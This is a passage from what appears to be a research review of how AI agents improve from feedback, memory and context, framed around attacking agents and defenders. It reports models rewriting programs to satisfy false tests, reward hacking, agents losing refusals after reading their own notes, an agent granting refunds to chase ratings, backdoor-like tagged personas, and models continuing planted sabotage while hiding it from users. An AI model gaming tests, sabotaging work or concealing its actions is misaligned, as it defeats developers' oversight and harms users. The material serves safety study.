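All the models did worse after feedback when some of the tests were false. On 184 problems, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs that passed the hidden tests fell from 68.9% to 60.5% after the first revision and to 51.2% after the eighth. With unaltered tests, it had kept improving. GPT-5 fell from 82.4% to 71.4% after one revision, then fluctuated and ended at 78.1%. GPT-5 often broke a program to satisfy a false test and repaired it when a correct test failed.

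Few of the changes looked like obvious cheating. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify them, and it agreed with their labels on 47 of 50 examples. For most models, 40 to 70% of the changes were "semantic drift", in which the new program solved a different problem from the one in the instructions. Writing the wrong answer directly into the program was relatively rare. In one case, a program for identifying prime numbers ended up counting 0 as prime and 2 as not prime, with comments explaining that the feedback required it.

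Models abandoned working programs when given false test results. It is debatable whether this is reward hacking, since a programmer who trusted the tests might also conclude that they had misread the problem. But it is good evidence on whether feedback steers models. Kwon and colleagues' flipped scores were also false feedback, but they were much less specific and hardly affected the outcome. No experiment has compared the two on the same tasks and models, so the difference could also come from the setup.

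Training affects how strongly a model follows such feedback. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on accurate test results, the changes they classed as reward hacking rose from 229 to 855. When the training also included false results, there were 85. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found a similar pattern for more deliberate exploits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in graders substantially more often than the related model DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks.

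This suggests that defenders could use false error messages to mislead an attacking agent, and perhaps get it to abandon a method that was working. The effect may not last, because an agent that can check its progress in another way might recover, as GPT-5 partly did, and a developer could train a model to distrust messages from its target.

### Choosing what to try

An agent only gets feedback on what it has tried. If it settles on a mediocre attack after one success, it won't find out that another would have worked better. If it keeps switching, it won't make good use of what it finds.

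Researchers usually study this with bandit problems, named after slot machines. On each turn the agent picks one of several options and receives a reward, without seeing what the others would have paid. Its regret is the amount it lost by not making the best single choice every time, judged in hindsight:

R_T = Σₜ [r(a*) − r(aₜ)], summed over turns t = 1 to T

Here aₜ is the option the agent chose on turn t, a* is the option with the highest average reward, and r is an option's average reward. Dividing regret by its largest possible value gives normalised regret, which ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose three options always give rewards of 75, 50 and 25. An agent that tries each once and then sticks with the best has a regret of 25 + 50 = 75. Over ten turns, the largest possible regret is 10 × 50 = 500, so the agent's normalised regret is 0.15. An agent that always picks the worst option has a normalised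 regret of 1.

Early results were poor. According to Song and colleagues, several bandit studies from 2024 and 2025, including those by Krishnamurthy and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, showed that language models often needed artificial help and still couldn't compete with standard algorithms.

Some newer models do as well as those algorithms on easy versions of the problem. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on three options like the ones above, with meaningless names such as "f4tjo5". Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15 or 0.16, about the same as the standard algorithm UCB1, which gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried. The prompt helped by already listing the average reward from each option. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, with a regret of 0.29 to 0.47.

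The researchers then gave the options misleading names. Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90 when the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest". OLMo's regret reached 1.00 in a version about recommending clothes, meaning it chose the worst option on every turn. These labels mostly didn't mislead Gemini, but its regret was 0.56 in the clothing version when the labels described real garments misleadingly. An attacking agent could make the same mistake by choosing a famous technique that doesn't suit its target, because its training data contains so many accounts of that technique working well.

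The models explored much more when rewards were negative. A model often stuck with an option it already favoured if that option gave a small positive reward. Clear failure messages might therefore help an attacking model more than partial credit, because they prompt it to try something else.

Noisy feedback makes the choice harder. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) had people and models press four buttons and, after 2 to 15 presses, name the one that usually lit up red. That button lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The best possible strategy was right 67.8% of the time. People were right about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

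The researchers then separated mistakes in choosing which button to press from mistakes in interpreting the results. Several reasoning models interpreted the results at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press, and the difference was statistically significant for nearly all of them. Longer reasoning cut the loss from misinterpretation by 10.9 percentage points on average and the loss from poor choices by only 3.0.

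Other tests show the same weakness. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to work out which of two partners was better. They usually committed to one within the first few rounds, and often to the wrong one. *CrashGym* (2026) let models run experiments before making decisions about simulated market crashes. Running experiments lowered average regret for all four models tested, clearly for three. However, the experiments the models chose themselves weren't clearly better than a fixed mix.

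But exploration has been improving quickly. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore text-based environments without a task. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the important places, objects and states, compared with 49.3% for the older GPT-4.1. Exploring first raised Opus's later success rate by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 2.0.

The largest jump has been on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover without instructions. According to Chollet (2026), people could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026. That September, Buntz (2026) reported in the trade publication *Research & Development World* that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one call to the next.

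Both runs used the same weights, so the extra 37 points came from how the software managed the context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup already let the model keep notes. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it did not get there by blind trial and error.

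These scores are strong evidence that language models can explore. It's still unclear how much the model relied on feedback, because nobody has rerun the games while giving the model false results. Astra may also have learned general habits for exploring games during training, which it could apply to new ones.

### Opponents that change

Regret compares an agent with the best fixed choice, which is a sensible standard when the target stays the same, but defenders often change. Suppose there are two attacks, and a defender blocks one on odd days and the other on even days. Over 100 days, either attack used alone succeeds 50 times. An agent that notices the pattern succeeds 100 times, for a regret of −50. An agent that always repeats what would have worked the day before follows the feedback perfectly but fails every time, so it would do better to ignore the feedback.

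A record of past success can also mislead when the defender learns from the attacks. If an attack works in eight of its first ten attempts and the defender then fixes the flaw, its recorded success rate is still 40% after ten more failures. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically for a player who can practise before choosing a strategy for the next game. The player can only find out whether a strategy works by using it, but each use teaches the opponent, so past wins can overstate the chance of winning again. The player may also abstain, and an attacker might similarly save a method that works instead of testing it further.

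Some methods for adapting to an opponent in effect assume that the opponent never changes. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a model reads the record of earlier negotiations and predicts how the opponent will respond by imitating the opponent's average past behaviour.

Language models can adapt when an opponent changes strategy, but perhaps not quickly. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested them on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. When the researchers switched the opponent's strategy partway through, the models recognised the change and adjusted, though more slowly than people did. Those models are more than a year old, and the opponent changed strategy only once. A defender who fixes a flaw after every successful attack would be a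 harder test, but only if the defender notices the attacks.

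## How long improvement lasts as experience accumulates

Most published experiments run an agent through a few dozen tasks, and the longer ones through a few hundred steps, so they can't directly show whether an agent would keep improving over weeks of use. Agents in these experiments tend to improve a lot early and then level off. Some later get worse, often because they keep rewriting their own notes.

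### Context compared with weight updates

Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment on the gain from past attempts was also the fullest comparison of the two ways an agent can keep what it learns, in its context or in its weights. Qwen3.5-9B worked through 109 tasks in four environments: fixing bugs in a Python library, organising files through an app interface, taking measurements in ScienceWorld and repairing queries to a financial database. It received each environment's tasks one at a time, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five different task orders.

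In some runs the weights stayed frozen and the agent could only reread its past attempts. In others, a policy gradient method called GRPO trained a small set of added weights after each round of attempts. This table gives the average success rates, in percent, that Mirtaheri and colleagues found:

| Environment | No adaptation | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python library (22 tasks) | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
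| File apps (21 tasks) | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| ScienceWorld (22 tasks) | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Financial database (44 tasks) | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Mean | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Context alone added 20.6 percentage points, and also training the weights with GRPO added only another 2.2. The smaller gain could be chance, but GRPO raised the average under all four ways of managing the context that the researchers tried, by 6.3 points in one case. Self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate the answers it would give with hindsight, helped with two of the four and hurt with the other two.

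So an attacker who can't retrain a model may be at little disadvantage, at least over runs this short. Retraining might matter more in longer runs. On the database, which had about twice as many tasks as the other environments, training the weights alone did as well as using context alone. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite a study by Fallah and colleagues in which weight updates beat context on an adversarial instruction-following task.

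Where an agent stores its improvements also determines what a defender or operator can undo. If the weights are frozen, wiping the memory returns the agent to its original state. Mirtaheri and colleagues retested an agent that had adapted through both memory and weight training on Python tasks it had already seen. It solved 43.8% with its memory and trained weights, 32.1% with the trained weights alone, and 23.6% with its memory and the original weights.

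### How old and new attempts compete for space

The agents had about 76,000 tokens for records of past attempts. On the Python library, where a single attempt could take 40 turns, this space filled up after about four tasks. The software could then either delete the oldest records to make room for new ones or stop adding records. By the last task, the agent's context held records from an average of 6.4 of the 21 earlier tasks when the software deleted old records, and 3.2 when it stopped adding new ones.

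The agents that stopped adding records still solved 35.6% of the Python tasks, compared with 39.4% for those that kept replacing them and 13.4% for agents with no records. Records from a handful of early tasks therefore produced about 85% of the gain. We would expect this if most of the benefit comes from learning how the environment works, which an agent only needs to do once.

The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. With past attempts in context, they searched the Python code less and almost stopped looking up the app documentation. They also finished in fewer turns, even if we count only successful attempts.

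But agents with past attempts in context also skipped checks that the current task needed. In one task, an agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. It asked each roommate for $31.25 instead of $29.75 and submitted without reading the requests back. On the database, agents increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first. Adding GRPO brought many of these checks back while keeping the lookups low. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the skipped checks caused the failures.

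Experience from one environment could also hurt an agent's results in another. Memory from any of the other three environments improved results on the Python library but worsened them on the file apps. An attacker's notes on one company's systems might similarly help or hinder its attack on the next company.

### How much frontier models gain

Larger models also benefit from experience, but they fall well short of what is possible. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested frontier models in six settings, including forecasting sales, exploring an unfamiliar database and playing poker. They measured how much of the available room for improvement each system used:

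gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

Here r_with is the average reward with accumulated experience, r_without is the average reward of the same system starting afresh each time, and r_max is the highest possible reward. An agent whose average reward rises from 40% to 55%, out of a possible 100%, has a gain of 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. By the same formula, the small model in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment gained about 29%, though on different tasks. Systems built to manage memory did no better overall than keeping the full history in context. Most of the best system's gain came from a few settings, and it gained very little at poker, the only setting with an opponent.

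*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on office work, such as finance and engineering assignments. The agents' weights are frozen, but their notes carry over. Each of the 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. Across 17 systems, detailed feedback and a second try typically added 5.3 percentage points.

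The format explains much of why these scores seem to show agents barely learning from experience. An agent that passes each level it reaches 75% of the time, without getting better or worse, will finish 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the five-level tasks and clear about 46% of the levels, because failing a level also means missing all the later ones. The best system's scores are close to these. If later levels are harder, that system may have been learning fast enough to keep up, but showing this would require running the same agent without its notes.

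### Returns to more examples

Even when experience keeps helping, each new example usually helps less than the one before. Researchers often describe this with a power law:

E(n) = a / nᵇ

Here n is the number of examples, E is some measure of error, a is a constant, and b determines how fast the error falls. If b is 0.5, the agent needs four times as many examples to halve its error. At that rate, an error of 20% after 16 examples would fall to 10% after 64, 5% after 256 and 2.5% after 1,024. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as many examples, so if b were 0.25, it would take 16 times as many.

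The exponent of 0.5 is only an illustration, and real agents may follow a different curve or none. If it did hold, the context window would soon limit further improvement. At 10,000 tokens per record, a million-token window holds 100 records, which would bring this agent's error down to 8%. Reducing the error to 2.5% would take 1,000 records, ten times what the window holds.

Small reductions in error can still matter a lot to an attacker. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, each with the same independent error rate, and a mistake at any step ruins it. The attack succeeds about 1% of the time at 20% error, 12% at 10%, 36% at 5%, and 60% at 2.5%. A defender who saw only completed attacks could think the agent was learning faster and faster, even though each halving of the error took four times as much experience.

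Giving a model many examples does not guarantee a large gain. As context windows grew, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied "many-shot" learning, which fills the context with hundreds or thousands of worked examples. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this approach as a baseline in *Agentic Context Engineering*, giving DeepSeek-V3.1 as many training examples as would fit. Its average score rose from 42.4% to 46.0% on AppWorld, a set of tasks using everyday apps, but only from 69.1% to 69.6% on two sets of financial questions.

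### Playbooks and the cost of rewriting them

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) stores lessons instead of whole examples. It keeps a "playbook" of short entries, such as useful strategies or common mistakes, and updates it in a loop. The model attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. In a separate step, it reviews what went right or wrong in the attempt. It then condenses these lessons into a few new entries, which ordinary code adds to the playbook. The code also counts how often each entry has helped or harmed, and removes near-duplicates.

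With ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld rose from 42.4% to 56.1% as it worked through the test tasks, or to 59.5% if it practised on other tasks first. In both cases it never saw the right answers and relied on signals such as whether its code ran. On the financial questions, practising with the right answers raised its accuracy from 69.1% to 81.9%.

ACE adds entries instead of rewriting the playbook because rewriting can destroy it. An earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had the model rewrite all its notes after every step. In one AppWorld run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this "context collapse".

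Notes can also get worse gradually. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, a different group, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), let four frontier models manage their own notes over 400 steps of visual puzzles. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above its score without notes. GLM 5.2 ended where it had started, at 22%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended at 18%, down from 28%.

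Some drop from the peak is expected even if nothing has changed, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. A controlled comparison using GPT-5.4 is more convincing. The model got the same puzzles in the same order each time, and only what it could do with its notes changed. After 400 steps, it solved 43.2% of the test puzzles when it could rewrite old notes, 64.0% when it could only add or delete them, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records instead of notes.

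Updating the notes lowered performance even when the updates came from correct solutions. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 repeatedly updated its notes using the right answers to 33 puzzles, then tried the same puzzles again. Its average success rate fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds.

One reason is that a lesson can lose the conditions under which it applies. A note that says "try this when the page has no search box" might be shortened to "try this". The model also merged lessons from unrelated puzzles, and when the puzzles were too similar, it wrote notes that failed on slight variations. In an online shopping test, one bad note made the agent keep going to the next page of results when it should have bought the product. Deleting that note raised the success rate.

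Compaction carries a similar risk, because an attacking agent could lose the detail that made a method work, such as the software version it applies to. Defenders shouldn't rely on this, since the agent's software can simply save the raw records as files for the agent to search when it needs a detail. However, the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) reports that errors can spread through a memory that grows without limit.

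### How much experience fits in a context

Epoch AI, a research group, wrote that context windows were growing 30-fold a year, when Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a million-token window. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the same size for a leading model released in November 2026, so the context windows of frontier models have grown far more slowly than that.

How much experience a million tokens can hold depends on how the agent records it. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens can hold about half an hour of screen recordings at two images per second, and that eight months of recordings would take 10 billion. Text is much more compact. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that a person reads and thinks 100,000 tokens' worth of text in a working day, so a million tokens would cover about ten days, which is close to Amodei's estimate.

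But AI agents produce text much faster than people do. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.2's output at 103 tokens per second, which would fill its context window in under three hours of continuous writing. Over a month, it would fill the window more than 250 times, not counting anything it read. An agent's memory after weeks of work therefore depends mostly on its notes and summaries.

Models don't always use a long context well. Epoch AI describes simulated vending-machine businesses in which models went off track and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. It also says that models can fixate on earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so users often start a new one. But when Zhang, Lin and colleagues padded a prompt to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than 4 percentage points. These findings are compatible because irrelevant padding is probably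 easier to ignore than a long record of similar attempts, some of which failed.

### When the target changes

Most of these experiments had reliable graders and environments that didn't change in response to the agent, but real attackers often have neither. When a defender fixes a flaw or replaces a password, the attacker's notes about it become useless.

The closest test of how long improvement lasts is the database exploration task in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, although it involved no opponent. The agent answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and earned more reward for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and reformatted columns, which made some of what the agent had learned wrong. Frontier systems often kept relying on early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

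Asawa and colleagues also split each system's gain across the benchmark into what carried over right after a change and what the system learned afterwards. For GPT-5.4 with its full history, almost nothing carried over, so its gain came from repeated exposure to the same version of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most but was slower to learn new information.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found similar trouble with methods that store lessons in a prompt. Qwen3-8B predicted whether a company's share price would rise in the 30 days after its annual report, learning from one year of reports at a time. A playbook made by ACE helped with years it had already covered but not with later ones. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, produced generic financial advice and also did worse on later years.

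In another test, some facts on Wikipedia changed from month to month and others stayed the same. GEPA picked up the changed facts better than any other method, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect. An agent revising its notes after a patch could likewise overwrite notes that were still true. These tests are weak evidence of how well a frontier agent would cope, because share prices are very hard to predict and the model is small.

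Faster patching can sharply reduce how many of an agent's discoveries about a target still work. If the agent makes five useful discoveries a week and the defender's changes invalidate 10% of the working ones each week, the number that still work levels off at 5 / 0.1 = 50. If the changes invalidate half of them each week, it levels off at 10. In that second case, the agent's notes would contain 260 discoveries after a year, and about 4% would still work.

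Stale notes would do the most damage if the agent also skipped checks, as Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents did. The agent might waste attempts on methods that no longer work, and each failed attempt gives the defender another chance to detect it. But a stale password fails at once, and an agent that records the failure can avoid trying it again. Some knowledge stays accurate after a patch, such as how a company organises its servers or how quickly its staff respond to an alert.

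Improvement also depends on the quality of feedback. ACE worked well on AppWorld without being given the right answers because the agent could see whether its code ran. On one of the financial tests, labelling terms in company reports, it had no such signal, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% as it learned from its own unchecked answers. An agent breaking into a server would get feedback more like AppWorld's. Evading a monitor that silently records its actions is more like the financial test, so the agent could fill its notes with wrong lessons about avoiding detection.

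If nobody patches the target, the notes stay useful. The keys that agents left in OpenAI's repository in July 2026 still worked for a different model days later. Gains would still level off as the agent ran out of things to learn, but an agent that kept its raw records would be unlikely to get worse. Many companies also run the same software and patch it at different times, so a note that no longer works against one company may still work against another.

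## Whether context can change a model's aims

An agent that attacks a server because its operator asked it to is following orders. It would be more worrying if an agent with harmless aims could pick up harmful ones from its own notes. An aim is an outcome that an agent works toward in many situations, changing its methods when one fails. A habit is only a way of acting that the agent repeats.

Adversarial behaviour can come from a user's instruction, the model's weights or its context. A security firm's agent breaks into a test network because a user told it to. A model whose training rewarded cheating may keep cheating after release. An agent that has behaved well for a month might start to cheat after reading notes by other agents that cheated.

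Instructions also reach the model through its context, but testers can give the same instructions before release and see what happens. A tendency in the weights is present in every copy of the model, so testers at least have a chance of finding it. If a model takes up a harmful aim from its context, testers may have had nothing to find. This is the only case in which a model that deserved to pass its tests becomes adversarial in use.

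Wiping the context is a rough way to tell these cases apart. A tendency in the weights survives the wipe, while one that came from the context disappears, though it may reappear in any other agent that reads the same text. The test is rough because training also determines how a model reacts to what it reads. In the Bayesian picture, for example, context can only strengthen a hypothesis that the weights already represent, and that hypothesis could be a harmful character.

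### Bad advice that carries over to other subjects

A model is misaligned if it acts in ways that its developers and users wouldn't want. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples could make it misaligned in general, which they called emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code might also start giving dangerous medical advice.

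Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, tested whether examples in the context could do the same while the weights stayed fixed. They showed 16 questions with bad answers, all on one subject, to 11 models from four families (Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen). One answer recommended cryptocurrency instead of a savings account for a child's education. They then asked the models open-ended questions about other subjects, and GPT-4o scored how well each answer fitted human values. Without the bad examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers.

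After 16 examples of dangerous financial, medical or sports advice, Gemini 3 Pro's answers were misaligned 21% of the time, Grok 4's 6% and Kimi K2 Thinking's under 2%. Harmless falsehoods, such as the claim that you can use a person's true name to curse them, also led to misaligned answers. After 16 of these, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 24%, the highest of the nine models tested on them. The paper gives an overall range of 1% to 24%, which excludes a few models that the examples affected little or not at all.

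Two examples of common misconceptions were sometimes enough to make a model give harmful advice. After examples claiming that red makes bulls angry and that people use only a small part of their brains, Gemini 3 Pro advised someone who needed money quickly to gamble their savings at a casino. Larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones in five of nine comparisons and less susceptible in only one. Letting models reason in writing before they answered didn't make them less susceptible.

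Afonin and colleagues think the cause is a conflict between giving safe answers and following the pattern of the context, both of which models learn in training. The models often recognised the danger, and 67% of the written reasoning behind misaligned answers mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. When a good swimmer who had never scuba dived asked about trying the equipment in the ocean without a course, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that safety warnings "would break the pattern" and answered, "Nothing bad will happen."

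If this explanation is right, telling the model whether to put safety or the context first should change the results, and it did. Adding "Prioritize Safety" to the prompt cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 24% to 1%, while an instruction to prioritise the context raised it to 41%. The instruction to prioritise the context made little difference to Grok 4. A model that had adopted a harmful aim would probably not drop it so easily. These models seem more likely to have been completing a pattern they recognised as bad.

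The prompt's format also encouraged this, because it was a list of questions and answers with the last answer left blank, which a model will tend to fill in the same style. The researchers didn't test what happens when the bad answers appear as the model's own earlier turns in a conversation.

Including some true examples greatly weakened the effect. When a quarter of the examples were false, the four models tested gave misaligned answers 0.4% to 1.6% of the time. Even with three quarters false, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 8%, a third of its rate when every example was false. An agent's notes from ordinary work would probably be mostly correct, so the headline figures overstate the risk for such an agent. But a rate of 0.4% could produce many misaligned answers in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

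Insecure code, the material that started this line of research, had no such effect in context. Four models shown 64 examples gave no misaligned answers to general questions. Afonin and colleagues suspect that the examples looked too different from the questions, since Qwen3 Max replied to a question about a hangover with a Python program. The null result is only slightly reassuring about coding agents, because an agent that has read a lot of bad code will usually be asked for more code, which the experiment didn't test.

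### Harmless facts and harmful characters

Context can also change which character a model plays. In a 2026 experiment described in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B true, harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birth in Austria near the German border. Each fact was presented as a question with a first-person answer, and none identified him on its own.

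After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time when asked for its name, parents or birthplace. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, also fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from 91 to 74.

The change followed the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues had found. Models differed in how far the new identity affected their other answers. GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

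Berczi and colleagues could also trigger the character with a formatting tag. They tagged the Hitler facts and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then played Hitler when a question carried the tag and stayed much closer to a normal assistant when it didn't. Swapping the tags reversed the pattern. A tester who asked only untagged questions could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

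The method failed on three other sets of examples (German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names), where even 90 examples produced essentially no change. The researchers suggest that context can only bring out a coherent character that the model learned well in training. This supports the sceptics' view, because the model selected an existing character rather than building a new one. An agent's log of break-ins might also suggest a familiar character, such as the rogue AI of fiction. The nearest evidence comes from a test based on the Terminator films, in which the machine is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. A single example set in 1984 made GPT-4.1 answer as the killer 44% of the time.

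But the models may only have been playing a role. A reader who tried to repeat the experiment found that Llama often discussed "the person being described" instead of answering as him. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that personas from context are "largely role-play". Their early experiments suggest that fine-tuning produces deeper personas.

### What memory does to a model's caution

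Nobody would deliberately give a working agent a list of facts about Hitler, but harmful text can still get into the memory of an agent that keeps notes between tasks. An attacker can plant the text, perhaps on a web page that the agent takes notes on, or the agent can write it after drawing a bad lesson from ordinary work. Text the agent wrote itself is better evidence on whether a safe model can go wrong with no attacker involved, because planted text shows only that outsiders can mislead an agent.

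In one experiment, an agent refused far fewer harmful requests after reading its own lessons. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software bugs and summarise the strategies it had used. They then asked it to write malicious code, with and without those summaries:

| | Refused | Attack succeeded |
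|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With memory | 54.4% | 20.6% |

The summaries came from fixing bugs, so they are unlikely to have contained anything like a harmful aim. The agent may have come to treat the malicious requests as more coding problems to solve. But the comparison was with an agent that had no memory, so any coding advice of similar length might have had some of the same effect. Either way, testers who examined only a fresh copy of the agent would have seen it refuse almost every malicious request.

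A simulated customer-service agent changed more suddenly. Shao and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then started to associate refunds with high ratings. This is the closest these experiments come to showing a new aim, since the agent seemed to be seeking good ratings at its employer's expense. But a simple habit of granting refunds would look much the same, and ten requests are too few to measure the change precisely.

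The researchers also wrote 40 sets of past experiences themselves, in which harmful shortcuts had earned good feedback. Seven leading models behaved safely in every case without these memories, but with them the average rate of unsafe behaviour was about 72%. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted misleading memories in a larger test of nine models. Each agent's memory mixed sound advice with subtly bad advice, such as a story about coffee relieving a migraine, with no medical caution. The agent handled three related requests, and the software saved each response to the agent's memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers.

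Averaged over all nine models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 76% in the first round to 80% in the third. When the simulated user gave biased feedback, it rose from 75% to 88%. Some of this rise probably happened because the later requests were harder, not because bad experience accumulated. On tasks that involved tools, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 78% to 89% even without any memory. The two models tested without memory on these tasks did about as badly as they did with it.

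Memory clearly affected the agents' advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice in 21% to 32% of cases without memory, depending on the round, and in 55% to 67% with it. Feedback also had an effect, and by the third round the same model's rate of unsafe advice was 80% with biased feedback and 55% without it.

These agents had become easier to lead into causing harm, but they weren't working toward anything harmful or against their developer. That is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on a model's refusals.

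### Inheriting a harmful record

Continuation tests come closer to that case. Researchers give a model a record of harmful actions, presented as its own work so far on a task, and see whether it carries on, stops or reports the problem. Most safety tests start from a clean record, so they can't show how a model responds to such a history.

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, ran a simple version with 17 models and 100 scenarios. In one scenario, the record shows the model asking for a leaked exam, paying for it and using it to plan its studying. The model then chooses between telling the instructor, asking the integrity office for a ruling, quietly using the exam, and sharing the answers with others. In half the runs, one extra sentence told the model to stay consistent with the strategy in its history. The table gives the share of harmful choices for some of the models:

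| Model | No extra sentence | Told to be consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

The extra sentence had little effect when all the earlier actions were safe, with no model making harmful choices more than 8% of the time. The large Claude and GPT models therefore needed both a harmful record and an order to follow it. This is closer to obeying an operator than to taking up an aim from context, although the operator might have given the order innocently, without knowing what was in the record. Larger models may have been more affected because they follow instructions more closely.

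Gemini and DeepSeek are better examples of behaviour that comes from context, because they often carried on without being told to. Gemini's rate of harmful choices fell from 76% to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado rearranged the options, so some of those choices depended on the order. The models also had to pick from a short list, with reasoning switched off where possible, so these figures may not apply to agents that reason before acting.

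UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a more realistic test. Four Claude models acted as research agents inside an AI company in 297 scenarios, and none sabotaged the research on its own initiative. The researchers then had another model generate realistic records of sabotage, cut each record off partway and let the Claude models continue. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

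Since these models never started sabotage on their own, the records almost certainly caused the difference. Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. When it continued from a record that included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning didn't match the work it presented to the user 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. All four models could tell these scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved differently because they suspected a test.

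These rates are far lower than in the compaction experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, in which Mythos 5 nearly always continued its attack on an open-source project. The experiments used different models, but they also differed in that the attack was a way to complete the assigned task, while sabotage works against it. Models may be much more likely to continue harm that helps them finish their work than harm that serves some other purpose.

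Ordinary work with agents can produce a milder version of the same problem. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that agents often cheat on very difficult tasks, and that agents that continue the project often don't mention the earlier cheating. The essay suggests that misleading write-ups help persuade these later agents that the work is sound. This evidence comes from one person's experience, not a controlled test, but the problem arose without a planted record.

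### Mallen's argument for spread during deployment

Alex Mallen, who disagreed with Byrnes about learning in context, thinks harmful aims could spread through a whole deployment in this way. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, he argues that this is the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment, where a model works against its developers in most situations rather than a few unusual ones. He still thinks it's quite unlikely with current models.

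He argues that a model that nearly always behaves well might still adopt a harmful aim in rare situations, such as when someone gives it an especially ambitious real-world task. Tests before release may never include such a situation. A deployed agent may also have access to far more computing power, and be able to influence more people, than an agent in a test.

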